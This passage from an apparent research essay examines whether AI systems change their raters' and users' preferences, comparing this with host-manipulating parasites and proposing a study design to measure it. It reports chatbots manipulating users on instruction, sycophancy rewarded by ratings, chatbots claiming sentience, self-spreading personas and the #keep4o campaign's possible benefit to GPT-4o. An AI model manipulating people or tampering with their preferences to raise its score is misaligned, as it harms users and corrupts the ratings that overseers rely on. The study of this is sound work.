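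A better design would choose the direction of persuasion at random. The chatbot would then sometimes argue that a scenario rated 8 deserved a 9, and regression would work against the chatbot as often as for it. The control conversations should also cover the scenarios. As Rahman and colleagues point out, comparing persuasion with unrelated chat doesn't show what a discussion without a persuasive aim would do. Thinking about the manager and the relative for five minutes might soften an extreme view whatever the chatbot argues.

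### Effect sizes that do not agree

Teng and colleagues report very large effects, which they say grew over the two weeks, but their numbers are inconsistent. The largest *d* is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. For the immediate persuasion index, they report a *d* of 0.181 with *t*(50) = 3.51, but with 51 people that *t* implies a standardised effect of 3.51 / √51, or about 0.49.

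A likely explanation for most of the large values is that they are the standard deviations of the changes, printed as if they were effect sizes. For a before-and-after comparison,

*t* = mean change × √(number of people) / standard deviation of the changes

The mean change over two weeks was 1.48 points among 26 people who heard arguments for strictness. If 2.269 is the standard deviation, *t* is about 3.3 and *p* is about 0.003. Multiplying *p* by three, to correct for three comparisons, gives about 0.008, which matches the paper. The other values for the ratings of immorality fit in the same way.

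Dividing each mean change by its standard deviation gives much more ordinary effect sizes. For strictness, the effect is 0.79 immediately and 0.65 after two weeks. For leniency, in all 47 people, it is 0.61 and 0.64. Because these figures use the spread of the changes rather than the spread within groups, they are not directly comparable with values of *d* from other studies. The effects are still substantial, but there is no sign that they grew, and regression has contributed to the later ones. With so few people, the winner's curse may also have inflated the estimates.

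Participants also rated how much punishment each person in the scenarios deserved. On the overall index, persuasion had a small immediate effect (*p* = 0.026), which had disappeared two weeks later (*p* = 0.62). Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, which may be why the effect was small and short-lived. But if participants' moral values had changed, one might expect their views on punishment to change too. The results fit a change in eight particular judgements better than the change in "foundational moral values" that the abstract describes.

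### How long shifts last

The four studies don't settle how long such shifts last. Rahman and colleagues saw one disappear within a session, and Teng and colleagues' two-week result is uncertain. The month-long study measured preferences at the end of 28 days of use, so it doesn't show whether a shift remains once people stop talking to a chatbot.

Results from other 2026 experiments are also mixed. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* describes an experiment with 400 people, some of whom had a conversation with an AI meant to make them more aware that they could be wrong. Their self-rated humility rose compared with the control group's, and the difference was the same 14 days later (a standardised effect of 0.41). Because the experiment compared them with a control group over the whole period, the result avoids the problem that weakens Teng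 and colleagues' follow-up. However, it relies on self-ratings of humility, which may change more easily than behaviour.

Most of the effect seems to fade over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments in which one conversation with an AI moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again, typically ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its original size. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

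These studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. An argument can give someone a reason they remember, whereas a neutral discussion of someone else's dilemma may only affect what they are thinking about at the time. No study has yet followed one kind of shift from the end of a conversation through the following days, weeks and months.

Many people talk to chatbots every day, so repeated exposure might make up for the fading of each conversation's effect. The best test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The researchers recruited 3,160 people and gave them four weeks to get used to a chatbot. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Their attitudes moved by 0.034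 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation about the subject.

The researchers say this is because occasions for such persuasion rarely came up naturally. The same limit may not apply to changes in how people feel about the chatbot itself, because every conversation gives them some experience of it. That could help explain why a month of ordinary use had a clearer effect in Shi and colleagues' study, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

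### Trying to manipulate, and succeeding

A chatbot's attempts to manipulate people are easier to measure than their effects, because developers can count the attempts in its replies without following up with users. These counts would be a convenient safety test if more attempts meant more influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health. The Google DeepMind study included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

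Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on which of two invented food supplements they preferred. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. One version of it was also told to use manipulative techniques, while the other was given only the goal and told not to deceive.

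Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if a person moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale on the same side, and as reversed if they crossed the midpoint. They then offered participants ways to act on their views. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment. In the finance experiments, they could ask to see an adviser and invest extra money, and in the health experiments, they could consult an adviser and pay for a trial of the supplement. The organisations and products were fictional, which participants learned only afterwards.

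Each cell gives the percentage of people with that outcome after reading the cards, after talking to the model with only a goal, and after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate:

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 47, 55, 56 | 17, 42, 49 | 58, 50, 59 |
| Belief reversed | 31, 46, 49 | 35, 62, 65 | 46, 41, 55 |
| Agreed to sign or seek advice | 34, 39, 40 | 17, 19, 20 | 20, 21, 21 |
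| Committed money | 12, 15, 15 | 52, 60, 62 | 10, 10, 11 |

In finance, the model changed beliefs much more than the cards did, and in public policy, moderately more. In health, it did better than the cards only at reversing beliefs, and only when instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. This weak result may not be specific to health, because the health cards, styled as focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive, and participants found the model repetitive on this subject.

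People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. The clearest behavioural differences from the cards were in signing petitions and investing money. The differences in donations and in both health behaviours were not statistically significant. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States.

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when the chatbot had only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

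Some techniques may have backfired. People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to adopt the model's position, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on sources of information were associated with more changes of belief. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when people were already resisting. The counts of each technique are also imprecise. The labels from the language model that produced them matched experts' labels on about 95 per cent of clear examples, but matched ordinary raters' labels on only 57 per cent of difficult ones.

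In finance, however, the version told to manipulate strengthened more beliefs than the other version, and in health it had more effect on both measures of belief. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so they cannot show whether using more of them explains these differences. Their conclusion that developers should measure attempts at manipulation separately from success is still well supported. A model that rarely uses manipulative techniques may influence people just as much by other means, such as a long list of one-sided facts.

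Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to the cards or the model, so regression to the mean would affect both groups equally and is not a concern. But they measured every outcome immediately, so the study does not show whether the changes lasted. Many of the outcomes are also closer to beliefs than to preferences. A participant who moves money from a safe fund to a risky one may still want the same profit but have a new opinion about how to get it.

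### Where the shifts came from

Teng and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both instructed the chatbot to persuade people, so their results show what a model can do when someone asks it to. The shift that Rahman and colleagues found did not come from an aim to persuade, but it also did not benefit the models.

The shift towards AI in Shi and colleagues' study would benefit a chatbot or its developer, but the developers had finished training the models before the experiments began, so the models weren't trained on whether participants came back. As with the sycophantic chatbot in the three-week study, the shift could be a side effect of a conversational style that raters liked immediately. These four studies make it likely that conversations can shift what people choose, value or believe, at least for a short time. None of them shows a system that learned to cause a shift because the shift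 raised its score.

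## What parasites and optimising systems have in common, and where they differ

The table compares the main cases, and its fourth column gives the process that could favour each change. One such process is product selection, in which a company keeps the versions of a product that people return to.

| Cause | What changes | Who benefits | Process that could favour it | Evidence of specificity | Evidence of benefit | Main rival explanation |
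|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toxoplasma* | rats and mice avoid cat urine less | the parasite, if a cat eats the rodent | natural selection | plausible in rats, doubtful in mice | indirect only | inflammation that makes rodents less cautious in general |
| Brain fluke | killifish make more conspicuous movements | the fluke, if a bird eats the fish | natural selection | weak: a muscle fluke has a similar effect | strong, but from one pair of pens | other parasites, or differences between the two sites |
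| Hairworm | crickets enter water | the worm, which mates there | natural selection | good: thirsty crickets drink but rarely climb in | clear: on land the worm dries out | thirst, now unlikely |
| Ant fungus | ants climb and bite a leaf or twig | the fungus, which grows from the dead ant | natural selection | good: ants bite twigs where leaves would fall too soon | indirect: the place suits the fungus | illness, which doesn't explain the bite |
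| Recommender trained for long-run clicks | simulated users' tastes or opinions | the recommender, through its score | training | users become more predictable | higher scores in simulation | real tastes may not respond this way |
| Chatbot trained on simulated ratings | mainly the chatbot, as most users' preferences stay fixed | the chatbot, through its score | training | good: it targets the users who reward it | higher ratings | it exploits preferences users already have |
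| ChatGPT, after a month of daily use | more people would discuss personal issues with an AI | the company, if they return | product selection | fairly good: no rise with non-personal topics | none: only stated choices | new beliefs about AI, or uneven dropout |

The hairworm has the most complete evidence of both a change in host behaviour and a benefit to the parasite. For *Toxoplasma*, the change is well documented but the benefit is not. The AI cases tend to have the opposite gap. Training records show exactly what raised the score, but there is little evidence that real people's preferences changed.

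### What the cases share

None of these changes requires intention, so finding no sign of a plan in a model's reasoning doesn't rule out preference tampering.

Parasites and optimising systems can also get much of their benefit from a small group of susceptible hosts or users. Birds mostly ate the killifish with the most cysts. Suppose cats catch 2 in 100 healthy rats each month. If infection makes 5 rats in 100 reckless and cats catch half of those, they will catch 2.5 reckless rats and 1.9 of the others, or 4.4 in every 100 infected rats. The parasite's chance of reaching a cat more than doubles, although 95 of the 100 rats behave normally. The chatbot gained in a similar way when it learned to encourage the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful advice. In both cases, the average change in behaviour is a poor guide to the benefit.

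Finally, a real change may still be a side effect. The nylon thread made wasps desert their nests, and the chatbots briefly shifted people towards values such as achievement, but neither the thread nor the chatbots could benefit from these changes.

### Behaviour and judgement

A parasite benefits from its host's behaviour, whereas a system trained on ratings benefits from the rater's recorded judgement. The hairworm needs the cricket to be in the water, whether or not the cricket has come to like water. If a nurse's rating of 6 for a summary raises the system's score, it does so even if the nurse never uses the summary. Recommender systems fall in between, because companies treat a click, which is a behaviour, as a judgement.

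A system can therefore get higher ratings by doing better work, deceiving the rater or changing what she likes, and the rise in ratings doesn't show which of these happened.

### Generations and updates

Natural selection requires inherited variation and usually takes many generations. Training directly adjusts a single model to raise its score, and in the experiments with simulated users it produced harmful replies within a few rounds. Hosts can evolve defences over a long association with a parasite, but raters have only the defences they can learn while the model is being trained.

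Training can also stop, while parasites remain under selection for as long as they reproduce. Once developers freeze a model, changes in its users can shape only the next version. Developers can repeat a training run with one thing changed, which biologists cannot do with the evolution of a hairworm.

Developers have more control over evaluators than biologists have over wild hosts. Developers can replace raters, warn them, or compare their judgements with those of people who have not used the system. But a warning may not be enough, since telling people that a flattering reply came from an AI did not reduce the reply's influence on them.

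### Personas that users spread

Parasitology has been applied to AI most directly in work on text that users copy. In 2025 Adele Lopez, an AI researcher, described chatbot personas that seemed to get their users to spread them. Her later work, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), draws on hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts.

From about April 2025, many users of GPT-4o reported that their chatbots had "awakened". These chatbot personas said they were self-aware and wrote at length about "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity and growth. Users shared these texts online and posted less and less about their earlier interests. Lopez found that in about 30 per cent of cases the persona began to direct a project. Some users published "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others campaigned for AI rights or saved "spores", descriptions that let a particular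 persona continue on another model.

Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user. She thinks most of these relationships harmed users by encouraging false beliefs, manic states or compulsive use. But she searched for accounts of them and had no comparison group, so we cannot tell from her cases how often chatbots have this effect or how many of the users were already unwell.

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* (2026) asks what the comparison predicts. For Douglas, the parasite is the pattern of text that people and models copy, and the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be kind, even sincerely so, while the text behind it spreads at the user's expense. In biology, how much harm a parasite can afford to do depends partly on how it spreads, and Douglas applies this to the personas:

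| How the text spreads | Biological counterpart | Harm to users that it could tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| through a long relationship with one user | direct contact | low, because the user must keep coming back |
| through users who post it for others | a carrier, such as a biting insect | higher, though visibly ill users may persuade fewer people |
| through the training data of later models | contaminated soil or water | highest, because the user only has to upload it |
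| from one chatbot to another | direct contact between AIs | no limit from selection, because users no longer matter |

Three parasitologists read the post and found it broadly sensible. It makes four main predictions:

1. Within about a year, distinct strains should appear, each suited to a particular route, platform or kind of user.
2. Features that help the text spread, such as appeals for AI rights, should persist, while decoration such as spirals should change.
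3. If companies suppress the personas, versions that evade detection should appear within months.
4. Cases should separate into mild and severe ones, with fewer in between.

Douglas considers the prediction about strains the easiest to refute. If the personas still looked alike in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. If the same personas used several routes at once, parasitology would be a poor guide to them.

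### Are there strains yet?

Reports from the second half of 2026 mostly describe a single movement. *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026) describes one belief, centred on AI consciousness and rights, that appears on Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, which found that users tried to spread the message through posts, newsletters, websites, books and custom chatbots. Some seemed to be writing so that their text would end up in the training data of future models. This looks like the mixing of routes that Douglas said would count against the comparison.

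Brinsa also notes that many accounts drew little or no engagement. If few people read a text, few will copy it, so selection among versions will be weak. The training-data route doesn't depend on readers, but it is slow because a company must collect the text and train a new model on it.

The prediction about strains therefore seems to have failed so far, but the evidence is weak. The articles are about "spiralism", so they could easily miss a strain that had dropped the spirals and attracted, say, people hoping to get rich. The survival of the spiral symbol seems to count against the second prediction, but anyone who identifies cases by their spirals would miss those that had dropped them. Douglas also expected strains to take longer to appear if few people were affected. Loupia gives Lopez's figure of about 10,000 cases in 2025, which can only be a rough estimate given how she found them.

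A fair test would repeatedly sample the chatbot text that people post, without searching for any particular symbol. Testing the predictions about evasion and severity would require similar records.

### Sympathy, or selection at all?

Some readers of Lopez's account doubted that "parasite" was the right word. A user who believes that a chatbot can suffer may help it out of sympathy. On Lopez's definition, the relationship is still parasitic if it harms her. But if she has always wanted to relieve suffering, the chatbot has changed her beliefs about what suffers, not her underlying preference.

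Chatbots can encourage the belief that they are sentient. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages. Because the study included only people who reported harm, this figure does not measure how often chatbots do so in ordinary conversations.

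In replies to *Persona Parasitology*, some readers questioned whether the personas evolve by selection. One pointed out that they come from training, which adjusts a model to predict text or earn rewards. Companies then copy the finished model without errors, so natural selection has no variation to act on. Another suggested that GPT-4o had simply learned that vague spiritual talk pleased some users, and that new cases largely stopped appearing once the model was gone. A defender of the comparison pointed to cultural selection, in which people keep customs that work, such as ways of preparing food, without knowing why they work.

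Both processes could operate. Training might make a model prone to spiritual talk, and users might then copy and edit the seeds that work best. But according to CivAI, the behaviour usually seemed to appear without a seed. If so, most of the personas resemble each other because they came from the same model, rather than because users passed seeds to one another.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into these false beliefs, so the beliefs do not require selection among personas either.

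Lopez reports that about half of the accounts she tracked have stopped posting such material since August 2025, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. This fits the view that the model itself was the main cause, although OpenAI restored it within days. A family tree of seeds would be better evidence for selection if it showed edited versions spreading further than the originals.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

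GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon announced that GPT-4o would return. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then, 0.1 per cent of users still used it every day, according to company figures cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

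These users were evaluators, since their judgements helped decide whether a system stayed in use. To find out what they valued, Naito (2025) collected 150 Japanese and English posts from the first days of the protest for *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, and found users describing GPT-4o as a trusted partner or boyfriend.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely than others to demand rights (27.7 per cent against 14.9), but not clearly more likely to express grief. Some of the anger may therefore have been about how OpenAI removed the model, and such anger is weak evidence about whether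 the model had changed anyone's tastes.

The largest study, by Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to its removal, in 22,879 of them:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
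|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style or quality of the replies | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social values | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

*A post could count towards two reasons.*

Wu interprets many of these reasons as value that users formed through long use. That is plausible, but the posts cannot show it, because nobody measured what these people wanted before they used GPT-4o. The same post could have any of three explanations. Users may have always wanted a warm, attentive listener and found one in this model. They may have learned how to get good results from it, so that any replacement would be worse for them even if their tastes had not changed. Or using it may have changed what they wanted from a chatbot, or from other people.

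The campaigners are also an unusual group, since people who disliked GPT-4o had little reason to protest. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each, so some of the most active campaigners may have posted dozens of times.

Checking whether the newer models lacked what users missed can help narrow down the explanations. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models. An automated judge made by their company scored the replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.80 and 8.83 for the newer models, a difference that chance could explain (*p* = 0.115). GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, scored higher than GPT-4o on detecting a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 against 9.70).

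If the models were equally empathetic, users may have missed GPT-4o because they were used to it. But when scores are this close to the maximum, a difference is hard to detect. All three models also had instructions to be warm, and a fixed script cannot reproduce months of shared history. The judge may not have measured what the campaigners meant by empathy.

The campaign benefited the model, at least for six months, and Lopez came to doubt that the model had succeeded by luck. CivAI quotes an OpenAI employee who received many pleas for GPT-4o's return that were "clearly written by 4o". But people who use a chatbot for most of their writing will probably use it to write a protest too, so these messages are weak evidence that GPT-4o was trying to save itself. None of these studies examined how OpenAI trained the model, so they cannot show preference tampering.

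### Endorsing a changed preference

People, unlike rats, can also reflect on a change in their own preferences and welcome it. Someone who learns to love opera would rarely want to become indifferent to it again. Campaigners in the #keep4o movement publicly defended their preference for GPT-4o. Six months after the first protest, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the model's retirement a "calculated breach of trust".

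Such an endorsement deserves some weight, but the system may have influenced it too. The altered Bob also approves of his conspiracy theories. Some of the people in Lopez's account changed their minds after an outside challenge. One had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious, until a newer model disputed the idea. Another apologised on Reddit for every earlier post.

These two people could check the beliefs they rejected against facts, but a preference is harder to test that way. Researchers could ask people again what they want after they have spent some months away from the system and learned how it earned its ratings. If they still had the new preference, it would be harder to attribute their approval to the system's continuing influence. Losing the preference would not prove manipulation, because people who give up the piano may also lose their taste for playing.

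## How to measure preference tampering

No study of people has yet followed preference tampering from start to finish. The seven-step design below would do so. Researchers already use some of the steps, and the rest are proposals.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Evaluators rate the same blinded answer pairs before and after using the system | established |
| Researchers randomly assign them to the system, a comparison version or no system | established, except for the comparison version |
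| Test whether approval rises only for the system's own style | proposed |
| Test whether the shift raises the system's score | proposed |
| Test whether the shift grows as training depends more on later ratings | proposed |
| Retest after weeks without the system | established but uncommon |
| Preregister, replicate and report null results | established |

### Rating the same answers twice

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its AI assistant changes what nurses like in a summary of a doctor's letter. Researchers write 20 pairs of summaries with the same facts in each pair, one in the assistant's smooth, confident style and the other in a plainer style. The nurses choose the better summary in each pair without knowing which style is the assistant's, once before they use the assistant and again eight weeks later. The first round matters because people who already like confident writing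 may use the assistant more, just as bold animals may catch more parasites.

The researchers should also tell the nurses that both summaries have passed the same check for accuracy. Otherwise a nurse might choose the confident one because she has come to believe that confident summaries contain fewer mistakes, which would be a change in her beliefs rather than her preferences.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a small precedent for this step. Ten people returned after three days to judge the same stored pairs of answers, with their earlier choices hidden. Their choices were less consistent when they had found one answer only slightly better. Larger studies also show that people often contradict themselves without outside influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a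 kidney. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Repeating a few pairs within each session, as Keswani and colleagues did, shows how much of a later change is only noise.

A choice between two answers can't show whether approval has risen or fallen overall, so the nurses should also mark whether each summary is good enough to use. One measure can change while the other stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, all on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start.

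### Three groups

The researchers randomly assign the nurses to one of three groups for the eight weeks:

- The first group uses the assistant, which its developers retrain every week on that group's latest ratings.
- The second group uses a version that starts out identical and gets the same amount of retraining, but on ratings from nurses who have never used either version.
- The third group works without an assistant.

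Both versions can learn what nurses already like, but only the first can gain by changing what its own users like, because only its training includes their later ratings. The second group therefore gets everything except the suspected cause, like the wasps that Starks's laboratory handled without inserting a thread. Comparing the second group with the third shows the effect of simply using such an assistant.

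Random assignment is standard in this field, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. The comparison version is new and is the expensive part, because it needs a second training process and a steady supply of fresh raters.

Eight weeks is a guess, but a single session would probably be too short. In the Chatbot Arena votes, people were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, which suggests that their standards change slowly.

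Searching existing rating data for signs of tampering would be cheaper. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that such data rarely record what raters had seen before, how long they had worked or when they took breaks. They suggest that stressful work could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, a bias that averaging over more raters would not remove. They have not yet tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to give all three groups the same workload.

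### How many evaluators

Suppose the nurses in every group choose the assistant's style in 50 per cent of pairs at first. Eight weeks later, the figure is 60 per cent among those who used the assistant and 54 per cent among those who worked without one. The induced preference shift is:

(60 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 6 percentage points

Individual nurses will change by different amounts. If these changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the number of people needed in each group is:

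2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 6² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, which is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of this size. To allow for a fifth of the nurses dropping out, the researchers must recruit about 219 per group.

With only 25 people per group, the study would detect the shift less than one time in five. An estimate would have to be above about 11 points to be significant, which is nearly twice the true shift, so any significant result would be an overestimate. This is known as the winner's curse.

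The standard deviation of 20 is an assumption, and part of it comes from chance variation in the nurses' answers. If each nurse departs from her usual answer 20 per cent of the time, the top of the range that Keswani and colleagues found, chance alone would give the change in her answers over 20 pairs a standard deviation of about 13 points. Doubling the number of pairs to 40 would halve the variance due to chance and reduce the group size from 175 to about 140. Even with unlimited pairs, the group size would still be about 105, because real differences between nurses would remain.

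Small differences take many more people to detect. Suppose the figure for nurses who used the comparison version is 57 per cent. Then three points of the six-point shift come from using any assistant of this kind, and the other three come from training on the nurses' later ratings. Halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed, to about 700 per group.

Simulated nurses would not be an adequate replacement for the real ones. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 530 people with those of GPT-4o playing each of them. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models under test, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated judgements did. A simulation also cannot show how a person's preferences would change over eight weeks unless its designers already know how they would change.

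### Only its own style?

The nurses may have come to prefer the assistant's style specifically, or they may have become more open to any unfamiliar style. Comparing the assistant's style only with a plain one cannot distinguish these explanations, just as comparing cat urine with rabbit urine could not show whether infected rats had lost their fear of cats or of all predators. The researchers could add 20 pairs that compare the plain style with another polished style that the assistant never uses, such as a chatty one.

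| Style, compared with plain | Nurses with the assistant | Nurses without it | Induced shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's | 50% → 60% | 50% → 54% | 6 points |
| Chatty | 50% → 53% | 50% → 52% | 1 point |

The specific part of the shift is 6 − 1 = 5 points. If the shift for the chatty style had also been 6 points, the specific part would be zero, and a general taste for polish would explain the result better.

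With 175 people per group, the 6-point shift would probably be significant and the 1-point shift would not, but to establish specificity, the researchers have to test the 5-point difference between them. The number of people needed depends on whether nurses who warm to one style also tend to warm to the other. If the two changes have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the study needs about 250 people per group. If the changes are uncorrelated, it needs about 500.

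A non-specific shift could still be tampering. If nurses become willing to accept any summary, the assistant's average rating rises too, just as a generally bold mouse is easier for a cat to catch. But many ordinary causes, such as tiredness or a growing pile of letters, also make people less demanding, so a non-specific shift is harder to attribute to the assistant.

### Does the shift raise the score?

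Infection left beetles more exposed but no more likely to die. Similarly, a shift in the nurses' preferences towards the assistant's style might barely raise its score, for instance if their ratings depend mostly on accuracy.

A rising score would not settle whether an evaluator's preferences had changed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on school mathematics problems, using rewards from model judges that never changed. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge.

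The researchers can separate the two causes by saving summaries from the first and last weeks and having nurses from two groups rate all of them, from 1 to 7, at the end of the study:

| Average rating of | By nurses who worked without the assistant | By nurses who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries from the first week | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Summaries from the last week | 5.3 | 5.7 |

In these invented figures, nurses who never used the assistant rate the last week's summaries 0.3 higher than the first week's, so the assistant has become better at pleasing people whose tastes haven't changed. Nurses who used it rate the last week's summaries another 0.4 higher, which is how much the assistant's score gains from the shift in their preferences.

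The effect of this benefit depends on how the ratings are used. A company that keeps whichever assistant has the highest average rating would reward the full 0.4. Training that compares answers with each other would reward only 0.2 of it, because nurses who used the assistant also rate the old summaries 0.2 higher, and a rise that applies to every answer doesn't affect the comparison.

### Does the shift depend on later ratings?

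If the assistant changes preferences because this raises its score, the shift should grow as training depends more on the ratings of people it has already influenced. The developers could train versions that get 0, 50 or 100 per cent of their ratings from their own users and the rest from fresh raters. Every version should get the same amount of training, because in the rat experiment with different levels of the parasite's enzyme, engineering the parasite seems to have weakened it, which made the comparison less clear.

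A steady increase would be good evidence that training on later ratings contributes to the shift, but the increase could arise in two ways. Training might favour confident summaries early on because they lead to higher ratings later, which would be tampering. Or the assistant's original style might slightly change the nurses' tastes as a side effect. Training on their new ratings would then make the assistant more confident, which would move their tastes further, even though each summary was rewarded only for pleasing the nurse who read it.

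To tell these apart, the developers could train two further versions on the same nurses' ratings. The first would credit each summary only with its own rating, and the second would also credit it with the ratings of later summaries. If the second version causes a larger shift, the system is changing people because doing so raises later ratings, as a recommender with a longer horizon can.

Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs with identical settings can produce different models. Results from hundreds of nurses who all use the same model are weak evidence about the training method, just as many killifish in one pen count as a single replicate. Suppose the average shift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 175 nurses per version and one run each, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 4.8 points, compared with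 2.1 if every run were the same. Spreading the nurses over ten runs per version reduces it to 2.5.

All this requires access to the training process, so in practice either the developers must do it or outside researchers must use small models that they can train themselves. The researchers should also study a harmless style, because an experiment on a taste for confident wording in summaries of invented letters is much easier to justify than one on a taste for dangerous medical advice.

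### Retesting, replication and null results

After the eight weeks, the nurses stop using the assistant. They rate the pairs again some weeks later, because a change can outlast its cause, as it seems to have done in the Berkeley mice. Suppose that after six weeks the nurses who had used the assistant choose its style in 57 per cent of pairs, and those who never used it still choose it in 54 per cent, so that three of the six points have lasted.

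People who give up one assistant may start using another, so the researchers should record which assistants both groups use in the meantime. A preference shift that fades does not rule out tampering, since even a brief shift can affect training.

It is difficult to keep people in a study that tests them more than once. Of the 1,410 people in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks, although the sessions were no more than a few days apart. Kirk and colleagues recruited from 1,500 people who had rated models two years earlier, and 530 returned. At Kirk and colleagues' return rate, a retest with 175 people per group would have to begin with about 500 per group.

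Before the study starts, the researchers should publish their definition of the assistant's style, the main comparison, the retest date and the rules for excluding people. Publication bias probably favoured large effects in research on parasites. In research on AI systems, it could favour null results if developers run the studies, since a company has an obvious reason to publish a null result and withhold a positive one. Outside groups should therefore repeat the study, and a public register would let readers see which planned studies were never published.

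### Measuring distance and limiting influence

Once researchers can measure a shift, a developer or regulator might want to limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose such a limit. At each point in time, they compare the preferences one would expect with the system to those one would expect under a baseline, and calculate the distance between them. The system must satisfy two conditions:

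sum of the distances over the whole period ≤ *B*

distance at each point in time ≤ δ<sub>max</sub>

*B* is a budget for cumulative influence. If the gap between the groups grows from 1 to 6 points over six weeks, the assistant has used 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 units. If the gap then stays at 6 points for ten more weeks, the assistant uses another 60 units, although nobody's preferences have moved further. The budget therefore penalises lasting influence much more than brief influence.

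Kanwal and Tran intend the second condition to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. With a limit of 5 points, an assistant could cause a shift of 4.9 points in one day without breaking the rule, while a shift of one point a month would break it within half a year. Limiting how much the gap may grow from one week to the next would match their aim better.

They suggest several ways to measure the distance but don't settle on one. One is the difference between averages. Another is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance people would have to move to turn one group's distribution of preferences into the other's. A third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well one can tell which of two distributions an observation came from. In bits, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

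The choice matters a great deal. Suppose every nurse who worked without the assistant chooses its style in exactly 50 per cent of pairs:

| Nurses who used the assistant | Difference between averages | Wasserstein distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| all choose its style in 52% of pairs | 2 points | 2 points | 1 bit |
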